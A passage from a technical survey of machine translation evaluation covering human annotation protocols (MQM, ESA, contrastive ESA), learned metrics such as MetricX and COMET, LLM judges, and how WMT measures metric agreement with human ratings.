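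Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with clear differences between them. They chose the weight for these practical reasons, so it doesn't show that readers find one mistranslation as bad as five awkward phrases.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) argues that two main severity levels are too few, since many errors fall between minor and major. It also argues that the standard MQM list is too long, with 36 subcategories in its core version, some of which overlap.

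Even trained annotators disagree. The six translators whom Freitag and colleagues hired for Chinese to English gave average scores between 3.50 and 6.27. Some of this spread may come from the texts, because each translator rated a different selection of documents. For English to German, one translator often marked awkward wording and another hardly ever did. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the agreement between pairs of MQM annotators in this data as 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper calls this significantly better than the agreement in direct assessment.

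### Experts and crowd workers on the same WMT20 translations

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-evaluate ten translations of the 2020 test set in each of these two directions. The ten included three human translations for English to German and two for Chinese to English. Six professionals per direction used MQM, and three of them annotated each segment. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals also rated the translations from 0 to 6. The table shows the rankings for Chinese to English.

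| Translation | WMT crowd, 0 to 100 | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 (3.43) |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 (3.62) |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 (5.03) |
| WeChat | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 (5.13) |
| Tencent | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 (5.19) |
| OPPO | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 (5.20) |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 (5.34) |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 (5.41) |
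| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 (5.48) |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 (5.85) |

WMT's crowd workers ranked the human translation last of nine, while both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations first and second. Freitag and colleagues found a negative correlation between the WMT scores and the MQM scores, but much of that correlation is due to the human translation. Among the eight machine systems, the two rankings put 18 of the 28 pairs in the same order, slightly more than the 14 expected by chance.

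WMT's crowd workers saw a reference instead of the source, which could also explain the difference, along with expertise. Comparing the two groups who rated from 0 to 6 is a better test of expertise, because both saw the source. The professionals still had an advantage, since each segment got three of their ratings but only one from the crowd. The professionals' 0-to-6 ratings produced almost the same ranking as MQM, which suggests that the choice of annotators mattered more than the detailed list of errors.

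One of the human translations from English to German was a paraphrase, made by linguists who reworded an existing translation as much as possible. WMT's researchers and translators ranked it last of ten, the crowd workers ranked it fifth, and both groups of professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues conclude that less expert annotators prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. MQM may reduce this bias because annotators have to identify an error before they can lower the score.

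### ESA

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise between MQM and direct assessment that costs less than MQM. The annotator marks errors as minor or major, without classifying them by type, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100, where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues used ESA with professional annotators for every human-judged language pair except English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, where they used MQM.

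The ranking uses only the 0 to 100 scores. Annotators also mark errors, which makes them look closely at the text, but no formula links the marks to the score. Two annotators could mark the same three errors in the bank example, and one could score it 50 and the other 75.

ESA annotators can also work too quickly to notice subtle errors. Popov and colleagues report that the median time per segment in earlier studies was 34 seconds for ESA and 49 seconds for MQM. They asked 13 professional translators to annotate part of the WMT24 English-to-Russian test without time pressure. The translators used a new protocol, RATE, with five severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. A second group, native Russian speakers with strong English but not necessarily any translation experience, used ESA.

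| Annotators | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT24 annotators, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Second group, ESA | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, RATE | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 |

The second group marked five times as many errors as the WMT annotators, though both used the same basic protocol. However, the second group's guidelines included extra examples of errors, and its annotators saw eight translations per task. Marking more errors also does not necessarily make the evaluation more accurate. Most of the research team works for Yandex, which built one of the systems evaluated.

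### Contrastive ESA

For 2026, WMT adopted contrastive ESA, in which annotators see several translations of the same document side by side. They mark minor and major errors in each one, tag omissions as "missing", and score every segment in steps of 5. The guidelines describe five quality bands. For example, a translation that scores 45 to 60 conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. Annotators complete a tutorial first and can change earlier scores.

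*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with professional translators on 97 English-to-Japanese segments from WMT25. A small test compared ordinary ESA with the new guidelines, showing one translation at a time. A larger test, with different annotators and ten translations, used only the new guidelines and varied the number of translations on screen.

| Test | Method | Time per segment | Difference between annotators | Difference when repeated | Stability |
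|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary ESA | 151.0 s | 15.9 | 5.9 | 0.964 |
| Small | New guidelines, one translation | 167.3 s | 13.4 | 5.5 | 0.962 |
| Large | One translation | 77.8 s | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| Large | Two translations | 55.4 s | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| Large | Three translations | 53.7 s | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| Large | Four translations | 59.3 s | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

Each difference is the number of points, on the 100-point scale, between two annotators' scores for the same translation or between two scores that one annotator gave it. The new guidelines reduced the average difference between annotators from 15.9 to 13.4 points, and showing three translations instead of one reduced it from 20.0 to 17.0. When annotators scored the same translation twice, their scores were slightly less consistent with three translations shown than with one, though this could be due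 to chance.

Zouhar and colleagues report a time saving of up to 31 per cent for three translations compared with one, both under the new guidelines. In the small test, these guidelines were slower than ordinary ESA. If both effects held for the same annotators, the saving compared with ordinary ESA would be about 24 per cent, but no test measured this directly.

Zouhar and colleagues did not measure statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference between systems. Their closest measure is stability, or how well a ranking from part of the data matches the ranking from all of it, with 1 for a perfect match. They write that the new guidelines improved stability, but their figures are 0.962 with the new guidelines and 0.964 with ordinary ESA. The evidence supports the claim that the new guidelines improve agreement between annotators, but not that they give greater power than ordinary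 ESA.

Other translations on the screen can influence a translation's score. Having a stronger one alongside it lowered the score by about half a point on average, while position on the screen made little difference. The number of translations shown had a larger effect. The weakest system averaged 58.0 when shown alone, 68.7 in pairs and 64.5 in threes. The human translation ranked fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three.

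### Judging weaker systems less often

At WMT26, annotators saw three translations at a time. WMT planned to use dynamic sampling so that it could afford to have people judge nearly every system. In dynamic sampling, annotators judge the leading systems more often because their order is usually hardest to determine.

WMT's announcement did not specify the exact rule for selecting systems, but WMT ran the evaluation with Pearmut, an annotation tool that has one. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) explain that annotators first judge every system on a few items. The program then selects systems with a probability inversely proportional to their rank, and updates the ranking as new scores arrive. If it selected one of 20 systems at a time, the top-ranked system would have a 28 per cent chance of selection, the tenth 2.8 per cent and the last 1.4 per cent. Pearmut can also show systems of similar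 quality on the same screen.

More judgements can correct early errors in the ranking. Suppose three systems average 90, 49 and 50 after five items, although the second is better than the third. The program will select the third system more often than the second, and the third system's average will tend to fall as more scores come in. If a system ranks too low because it was unlucky with its first documents, the error may take longer to correct, because low-ranked systems receive fewer judgements. The program always has some chance of selecting that system, so with enough judgements the ranking will still become correct.

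Ordinary significance tests are not strictly valid for data collected this way, because earlier scores affect which systems annotators judge next. Zouhar and Kocmi recommend a correction, such as giving more weight to judgements that were unlikely to be collected.

### How winning clusters are formed

The organisers sort systems by average score and test which differences are larger than chance would explain. WMT has often used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the segment scores of two systems together and checks whether one system's scores tend to be higher. The organisers then divide the list into clusters, placing a boundary wherever every system above it is significantly better than every system below it. The top cluster is the winning one.

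Systems in one cluster may still differ in quality. If A is significantly better than C, but B does not differ significantly from either, all three belong to the same cluster. With more judgements or more careful annotators, the cluster might split.

In the English-to-Russian study by Popov and colleagues, the WMT annotations for eight translations produced two clusters, one of which contained seven translations. The second group's ESA scores for the same texts produced six clusters, and the professional translators' scores produced seven. Popov and colleagues also applied the MQM formula to the errors that the WMT annotators had marked, and found four clusters instead of two. A large winning cluster can therefore mean that the systems are equally good or that the evaluation was too imprecise to separate them.

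### Cost and small languages

Freitag and colleagues estimated that each system needs 951 MQM ratings for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, to get a ranking close to the one from their full data, with about two of the 45 pairs of systems in the wrong order. According to the MQM guidelines, it costs roughly one US dollar to have three annotators rate a segment, so ranking ten systems would cost about $3,200 for English to German and $12,400 for Chinese to English. They also found that a fixed budget produces a more reliable ranking if annotators judge three consecutive sentences from many documents instead of long passages from a few, and judge the same sentences for every system.

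Many researchers skip human evaluation. Zouhar and Kocmi found no human evaluation in 55 of 82 papers on translation models from the main computational linguistics conferences in 2025. WMT used 158 annotators that year, or about ten for each language pair that people judged.

The WMT26 evaluation produced 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors, according to Kanojia and colleagues. Only 19.2 per cent of segment-system pairs had more than one annotation, so most scores came from one person.

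Languages such as Ladin and Ligurian have few speakers and even fewer qualified translators, so one person may judge most of the texts. That person's preferred dialect or spelling can then affect the whole ranking, and nobody can measure the effect without a second annotator. Showing translations side by side helps when an annotator is equally strict with all of them, but not when the annotator prefers one system's style. Training materials are also harder to provide for these languages. Zouhar and colleagues prepared contrastive ESA tutorials for 18 languages, including Northern Sámi but not Ladin or Ligurian.

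## Metrics built on neural networks, from mT5 to language-model judges

Researchers use the human ratings from WMT to train learned metrics, which are neural networks that predict how a person would rate a translation. Most learned metrics start from a pretrained multilingual model, so the same kinds of model now both translate and grade translations. For example, every version of Google's MetricX up to 2024 was a fine-tuned copy of mT5, the multilingual successor to T5.

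### How mT5 outputs a score

mT5 normally produces text, but a metric has to produce a number. Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *MetricX-23*, describe how they adapted it. The input is a single text, with the label "candidate:" before the translation and "reference:" before the reference. A reference-free version has "source:" and the source text instead of the reference. The encoder processes both parts together, so its representation of each word in the translation can depend on the words in the reference.

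The decoder then takes only one step. Normally, this step assigns a number, called a logit, to every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these logits into probabilities for the first word of its answer. Juraska and colleagues chose one reserved token that does not occur in normal text and trained the model so that this token's logit is the score. Any token would work if used consistently. They also tried replacing the decoder with a small output layer on the encoder, but this worked less well.

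During training, the program squares the difference between the predicted and human scores, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this squared error. If an annotator gave a translation 7 error points and the model predicts 4, the squared error is 9.

MetricX scores follow the MQM scale from 0 to 25, where lower is better. If the predictions are accurate, a one-point difference between two systems' averages is equivalent to about one minor error per segment.

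### Two stages of training on human ratings

Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-23 first on direct assessment scores and then on MQM scores. WMT had over 2 million direct assessment ratings for 40 language pairs, or about 1 million after averaging the ratings of each translation. MQM ratings are more reliable, but there were only about 114,000 of them, for three language pairs.

The metric scored single segments better when trained on both kinds of data than on either alone. For Chinese to English, it agreed with professionals about which of two translations was better on 51.5 per cent of pairs after training on direct assessment, 52.7 per cent after training on MQM, and 54.1 per cent after both. However, the second stage of training could make the metric worse at ranking whole systems. For English to German, it ranked 79.5 per cent of system pairs correctly after the first stage and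 73.9 per cent after the second.

The first stage uses z-scores, which correct for strict and lenient annotators. Most lie between −1 and 1, but a few are as low as −17. Because training squares each error, an error of 10 on one of these low scores counts a hundred times as much as an error of 1 on an ordinary score. Juraska and colleagues therefore replaced every score below −1 with −1 and every score above 1 with 1.

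### Synthetic examples for known failures

A translation identical to the reference should score at least as well as a machine translation that differs from it. MetricX passed this check only 31 per cent of the time after training on direct assessment alone, and only 46 per cent after both training stages.

Juraska and colleagues corrected this with synthetic training examples. Some paired a copy of the reference with a perfect score, and others paired an empty translation with the worst score. Adding about 2,000 examples of each kind to the MQM data raised the pass rate to 92 per cent and hardly changed the metric's agreement with human ratings.

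To train MetricX-24, Google added examples of translations that leave out content, add content, lack punctuation, or are fluent but unrelated to the source. For the public release, described in *MetricX-24 (XXL)*, it also added perfect translations several sentences long, because the metric tended to mark down long translations. Each type of example addresses a known failure, so the metric may still have others that nobody has noticed.

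### One model with or without a reference

MetricX-23 needed separate models for scoring with and without a reference. MetricX-24 is a hybrid model that does both. Its developers trained it on a mixture of examples with both source and reference, with only the source, and with only the reference. Users can leave out the reference when they don't have one, as in many WMT26 directions.

In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) replaced mT5 with the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Gemma 3 is decoder-only, so they converted it into an encoder, averaged its representations of all the tokens, and trained an added layer to turn the average into a score.

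The input to MetricX-25 also includes the two languages and, where it matters, the country. Without this information, a metric might mistake a correct translation between dialects for untranslated text. Another line specifies whether to predict an MQM or an ESA score. Little ESA training data exists, so Juraska and colleagues used direct assessment ratings instead, since both scales run from 0 to 100.

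MetricX-25 also drops the upper limit of 25 on scores, because WMT now uses long segments in which annotators can mark more than 25 points' worth of errors. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with MetricX-24 scores, although both metrics share the MetricX name and lower is better in both.

On the WMT24 data, MetricX-25 was better than its predecessor at comparing individual translations in all three language directions that had MQM ratings, but worse at ranking systems in two of them. The largest gain in comparing translations was in Japanese to Chinese, where agreement rose from 53.9 to 57.7 per cent. Juraska and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

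### COMET, CometKiwi and xCOMET

COMET, which the translation company Unbabel introduced in 2020, compares the texts in a different way. A pretrained encoder processes the source, the output and the reference separately and turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If these are *s*, *h* and *r*, a small network called a regressor receives

h, r, h ⊙ s, h ⊙ r, |h − s|, |h − r|

where ⊙ multiplies the lists number by number and the vertical bars give the size of each difference. The regressor learns from human ratings to convert all this into one score, and higher is better. Separate encoding saves computation, because a researcher who compares 20 systems needs to encode each source and reference only once. However, the regressor receives only a summary of each text, while MetricX can relate single words in the output to single words in the reference.

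CometKiwi works without a reference. It encodes the source and output together and learns to judge individual words as well as the whole sentence.

xCOMET gives an overall score and also labels the tokens that belong to a minor, major or critical error. It does not state what type of error it has found. GemSpanEval, the second metric that Juraska and colleagues presented in 2025, does. It is a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fine-tuned to write a list of errors, each with the wrong words, a severity and a category. A program then has to find those words in the translation, which is difficult if the error is a comma or a common word. In the English-to-German data from WMT24, 21 per cent of the marked passages occurred more than once in the text, so GemSpanEval also quotes the neighbouring words.

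Fine-tuning did not always help with this task. In Japanese to Chinese, the original Gemma 3 scored 28.4 out of 100 for marking the same characters as the annotators, while the fine-tuned GemSpanEval scored 25.3. Juraska and colleagues suspect that annotators' habits differ too much between years and languages for the training to carry over.

### From the GEMBA prompt to lists of errors

An LLM judge needs no training on ratings. According to *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026), the first such judge was GEMBA, which Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann presented in 2023. Its prompt gives the two languages, the source, the translation and optionally a reference, and asks for a score from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar).

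A later version, GEMBA-MQM, prompts GPT-4 to list the errors with their types and severities, and a program calculates the score from the list. The same judge can return different lists for the same translation, so the second version of GEMBA-MQM combines the scores from ten runs, which is more reliable but costs about ten times as much. The name "GEMBA" also does not show which model was the judge. Tencent's team, for example, used the prompt with GPT-OSS-120B, and these scores are not comparable with scores from GPT-4.

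Language-model judges tend to find more errors than people. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to annotate Chinese-to-English translations, and it marked 3.29 errors per segment, compared with 1.59 for human annotators. Many of the extra errors were real. For a Chinese sentence meaning that a battery is in use, the system's translation was "The battery is working", and a judge marked "working" as a major error. To bring the judge closer to the annotators, Wang and colleagues asked it to rate each error's severity from 1 to 5 and ignored errors rated below 3. This removed almost half of the errors and slightly improved the correlation with human scores.

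A language model may not need to list errors to score translations well. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026), a WMT26 entry, uses a prompt that asks GPT-5.4 for a score without listing errors or giving reasons. Garland and Berger tested a range of prompts, looked for those that separated good translations from bad ones well, and chose the cheapest of those that did about equally well. Scoring the official test data still took 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens.

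### TransRubric

A rubric judge checks a translation against a written list of requirements. TransRubric, which Tencent released with *Hy-MT3*, gives the judge the source, the translation, the user's instruction and a reference, if there is one. The judge looks for problems such as missing content, inaccurate wording, incorrect terminology and ignored instructions. It records the type and severity of each problem and gives a score from 0 to 100.

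Each published Hy-MT3 score is the average from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Missing translations count as zero.

Tencent's team reports that TransRubric outperforms other methods on the WMT26 evaluation data. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, it reached a combined agreement of 0.832 with human scores. Another entry with the same model reached 0.830, so most of the performance came from Gemini and the rubric added very little. The result is also weak evidence about the two judges used for the Hy-MT3 scores.

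A second test did use those two judges, on 651 translations between Chinese and English. TransRubric agreed with an expert-revised standard on 59.9 per cent of pairs, compared with an average of 54.7 per cent for ten professional annotators. Its scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, compared with 15.6 points across the ten people. Tencent's team concludes that TransRubric is far more consistent than human judgement, but repeated runs of one method should vary less than the opinions of ten people. It would have been fairer to ask each person to score the same translations repeatedly and measure how much their own scores varied.

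### One mistranslation, three kinds of grader

Suppose the source is "Die Ärztin sagte ihr, sie solle die Tabletten nicht mit Milch einnehmen", and the reference is "The doctor told her not to take the tablets with milk ." One system leaves out a word, and another paraphrases correctly:

| Output | Correct? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor told her to take the tablets with milk . | No | 74.3 |
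| The physician advised her against taking the pills with milk . | Yes | 15.1 |

The first output reverses the doctor's advice, but all 11 of its tokens occur in the reference, as do 9 of its 10 word pairs, 7 of 9 three-word sequences and 5 of 8 four-word sequences. The brevity penalty lowers its score by only 9 per cent for the missing word. The paraphrase shares no four-word sequence with the reference and scores 15.1 only because of exponential smoothing.

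A learned metric can give the paraphrase a good score because its encoder represents "doctor" and "physician" in similar ways. It is less certain to penalise the missing "not". COMET compares the embeddings of two sentences that differ by one word, so the score falls only if the encoder represents the negation strongly enough. MetricX can relate "to take" directly to "not to take" in the reference. If it predicts an annotator's score correctly, it should give about 5 points, for one major error. But five awkward phrases would also get a 5, so a user can't tell from the score whether the translation reverses medical advice. xCOMET marks errors in the output, but the missing word isn't there to mark, so it would have to mark the words next to the gap.

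A good LLM judge would flag the translation's omission of *nicht* as a major or critical accuracy error and suggest adding "not". The user can check this explanation against the source. The judge might also flag a false or trivial error, such as "doctor" not showing that the *Ärztin* is a woman.

### Do graders need to be large?

Larger versions of MetricX generally match human judgments slightly better. For MetricX-23, the table gives the percentage of pairs of translations on which the metric agreed with professionals. For MetricX-24, it gives an average score that also includes system rankings, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

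| Size of mT5 | MetricX-23, English to German | MetricX-23, Chinese to English | MetricX-24, with reference | MetricX-24, without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 59.6 | 54.0 | 0.705 | 0.683 |
| 3.7 billion | 61.6 | 54.1 | 0.714 | 0.699 |
| 13 billion | 61.9 | 54.8 | 0.716 | 0.712 |

Model size made more difference when the metric had no reference translation, probably because it then has to match meaning across two languages instead of comparing two texts in the same language. In ranking Chinese-to-English systems, the smallest MetricX-23 did better than the largest, ordering 87.6 per cent of system pairs correctly compared with 86.8 per cent.

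Prompted judges seemed at first to need large models. Kocmi and Federmann found in 2023 that GEMBA worked only with GPT-3.5 and larger models. Small open models have improved since then. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on WMT25 translations from Czech to German and from English to Italian and Ukrainian. They gave each model three worked examples and prompted it for a score, a corrected translation and a list of errors in a single response. None of the metrics in the table used a reference translation.

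| Grader | Parameters | Ranking systems | Comparing translations of a segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| MetricX-25 | 12 billion | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| EuroLLM | 9 billion | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30 billion | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| GEMBA-MQM, second version | Undisclosed | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Undisclosed | 0.88 | 0.61 |

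The two larger open models ranked systems almost as well as GEMBA-MQM, but all three were much worse than the trained metrics at comparing translations of a single segment. A judge can rank systems well even if it scores single segments poorly, because random errors average out. If its segment scores are typically off by 20 points, the average over 200 segments is off by only about 1.4 points (20 ÷ √200). The small judges also tended to give the same few round scores, which makes it harder to tell similar translations apart.

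Their lists of errors were less reliable too. Qwen3-VL reported 30,119 errors in the English-to-Italian translations. Guttmann and colleagues removed duplicates and entries quoting words that were not in the translation, which left 16,530. The same filtering removed less than 4 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's errors.

Guttmann and colleagues also write that their judges ranked systems more consistently than a second human annotator would, since the two annotators' agreement was only 0.71. But they compared the judges with the average of both annotators' scores. That average is less noisy than one person's scores and therefore easier to match, so the figures don't show that a small model is a better judge than a person.

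WMT's 2026 evaluation task asked participants to predict the new contrastive ESA scores. The title of the organisers' findings paper calls compact open models "competitive quality evaluators". The results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces from that paper show that a large open model is not necessarily a good judge. A judge built on Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, agreed with people less well than chrF did, although chrF had the advantage of a reference translation. The judges using Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were near the top. Small open models are therefore a reasonable choice for ranking systems if the researcher first checks them against human ratings in the relevant languages, but CompactQE's results give little reason to trust their scores for single passages.

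### Graders as teachers

Researchers can also train a small metric on a large judge's annotations, and the small metric needs much less compute to run. Wang and colleagues trained one reference-free COMET model on GPT-4o's annotations of about 31,000 translations and another on human annotations. The GPT-4o version correlated better with human scores in Chinese to English (0.513 against 0.470), but the version trained on human annotations did better in English to German (0.503 against 0.447). Wang and colleagues write that the GPT-4o version had the higher correlation in both language pairs, which is inconsistent with their German figures.

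The GPT-4o version did best on poor translations. Among the best translations, which made up over half of the test data, neither version's scores had a useful correlation with human scores. Correlations are always lower within a narrow range of quality, but strong translation systems mostly produce translations this good.

Models that grade translations are also used to train translation models. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes how Google's team used MetricX-24 without references to reward whole translations during reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned Gemma 3 marked individual errors so the training could penalise the wrong words instead of the entire text. A third grader, a prompted copy of the model in training, marked passages that a native speaker would not write. If all three graders fail to detect an error, such as a missing "not", their scores won't train the model to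 avoid it.

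## How far automatic metrics agree with human judgement

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same translations. WMT has run a shared task for this since 2008. The organisers take system outputs and human ratings from the General task, collect each metric's scores for those outputs and measure how closely the scores agree with the ratings. A metric's ranking depends partly on how they measure agreement.

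### Correlation and outliers

For years WMT relied on Pearson's correlation, r. It is 1 if metric scores rise in a straight line with human scores, 0 if the two have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

One very bad system can dominate this measure. Suppose annotators give three systems 85, 84 and 83 points, and a metric gives them 30, 31 and 32. The metric reverses the annotators' order, and r is −1. If a fourth system gets 40 from the annotators and 10 from the metric, r rises to 0.99, although the metric still ranks the three good systems in the wrong order.

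### Pairwise accuracy and soft pairwise accuracy

Developers usually want to know which of two systems is better. Pairwise accuracy measures this directly, as the share of system pairs that the metric and the annotators put in the same order. Take four invented systems:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 34 |
| B | 84 | 36 |
| C | 78 | 31 |
| D | 60 | 33 |

A, B, C and D form six pairs. The metric agrees with the annotators on A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D, and disagrees on A–B and C–D, so its pairwise accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67.

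The two mistakes count equally, although A and B are almost level and D is far worse than C. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) takes this into account. For each pair, a significance test on the human scores gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that the first system is better, and the same test on the metric scores gives another. SPA is the average of 1 minus the difference between the two. With invented confidences for the same systems:

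| Pair | Human confidence | Metric confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better than B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| A better than C | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| A better than D | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B better than C | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| B better than D | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C better than D | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The average is 0.71. The metric loses the most on the pair C and D, where the annotators were certain and the metric ranked them in the opposite order. It also loses some on A and D, which it ranked in the right order but with low confidence.

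Since 2024, WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) to measure how well metrics agree with human judgement at the system level. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) also calculated ordinary pairwise accuracy and got nearly the same scores, but SPA separated the metrics into 20 significance groups instead of 10. To save computation, their program averages segment scores for every metric, which is technically wrong for BLEU because BLEU pools its counts across segments.

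### Comparing translations of one segment

At the segment level, a metric can correlate with human scores across the whole test set even if it only measures how hard each text is to translate, because every system does badly on hard texts. To avoid this, WMT compares only translations of the same segment.

WMT's 2025 evaluation of metrics used an accuracy measure that accounts for ties. A metric gets credit for a pair of translations if it ranks them in the same order as the annotator, or if both rate them as equal. Many metrics give scores with several decimals and almost never produce exact ties, so the scoring program treats small differences as ties and uses the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy. This method can add ties but cannot break those already in a metric's scores.

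For 2026, WMT used pairwise difference Pearson (PDP), which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) proposed. PDP takes the difference between the scores of two translations of the same segment, and correlates the human differences with the metric differences over all segments. If an annotator gives two translations 90 and 60, and the metric gives them 80 and 70, the pair contributes a human difference of 30 and a metric difference of 10. Large differences affect the correlation more than small ones, so it drops only slightly when a metric misjudges two translations that are almost equally good.

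### The case against BLEU

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that Pearson's correlation is highly sensitive to outlying systems and made the problem widely known, as *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) recounts. BLEU's high correlations with human judgement in earlier years were therefore weak evidence that it could tell good systems apart.

A year later, Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft published *To Ship or Not to Ship*, which compared metrics by pairwise accuracy on a very large collection of human judgements. They concluded that relying on BLEU alone had held back better models and led to bad deployment decisions. WMT adopted pairwise accuracy for its metrics task the same year.

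In 2022, the organisers of the WMT metrics shared task concluded that neural metrics were significantly better than non-neural ones across different types of text, and that BLEU, spBLEU and chrF correlated poorly with human ratings. In 2023, an xCOMET ensemble ranked first, and BLEU and chrF were near the bottom.

### WMT25: judges lead on systems, references help on segments

The 2025 results did not follow this pattern. The table shows averages for the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

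| Metric | Type | Ranking systems (SPA) | Comparing translations of a segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with reasoning | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA, second version | LLM judge | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Word similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| spBLEU | Overlap | 0.784 | 0.551 |
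| BLEU | Overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | Learned | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET22 | Learned | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | Learned, reference-free | 0.526 | 0.484 |

LLM judges were best at ranking systems. At the segment level, the best metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which compare the output with a reference and are not trained on human ratings. YiSi-1 and BERTScore match words by the similarity of their embeddings, so synonyms can raise the score.

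Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level results surprising and say they need further analysis. Ties probably explain part of them. One of the control metrics uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. It was right on 19.3 per cent of pairs, which must be the share that annotators rated as equal. A metric that guessed at random and never predicted a tie would be right on about half of the remaining pairs, or 40 per cent of the total. Claude 4 was right on only 35.2 per cent. It is unlikely to be worse than chance at recognising good translations, so it probably gave equal scores to many translations that the annotators rated differently.

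The second version of GEMBA supports this explanation. It uses the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but combines ten scores per segment, which makes exact ties rarer. It ranked systems less accurately than GPT-4.1 did but compared individual translations more accurately.

### WMT26: judges lead on both

The *Hy-MT3* report reproduces the WMT26 results for eight translation directions from the organisers' findings paper and adds Tencent's own TransRubric. The last column is the average of the first two.

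| Metric | Segments (PDP) | Systems (SPA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric, with Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.744 | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET22 | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| xCOMET | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| CometKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

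This time LLM judges also led at the segment level, by a wide margin. The models were newer, and the measure had also changed. A judge that gives round scores is penalised less under PDP than under the 2025 measure, because it can miss many small differences and still get the large ones right.

chrF was clearly better than xCOMET and CometKiwi. Its lead over COMET22 is only 0.010 and comes entirely from ranking systems, since COMET22 was slightly better at comparing translations of a segment. The SPA scores are higher than in 2025 for every metric that appears in both tables, but the languages, texts and systems were different, so this is not evidence that the metrics improved.

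### Why did overlap metrics catch up?

One possible explanation is that WMT planned to base its 2026 references on machine output. Such references keep much of the machine's wording, which other systems may share, so counting the words or characters a translation shares with its reference could become more informative.

However, overlap metrics had already overtaken COMET22 in 2025, when professional translators wrote the references from scratch. chrF's lead over COMET22 in ranking systems fell from 0.080 that year to 0.028 in 2026. If the use of corrected machine output as references were the main cause of the lead, it should have grown.

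The quality of the references has a clearer effect. In the WMT25 human evaluation, the reference alone ranked first in five language pairs but ranked in the middle in English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. Lavie and colleagues compared the two groups and found that, with the weaker references, SPA was 0.152 lower for chrF and 0.151 lower for BLEU, but only 0.043 lower for COMET22. Several reference-free judges did better in the group with weaker references. A metric that counts matches with a reference is limited by the quality of that reference, and some WMT26 references were poor. Where the method of Kanojia and colleagues had not selected a translation by a leading commercial model, its pseudo-references scored up to 17 points below the best systems in human evaluation.

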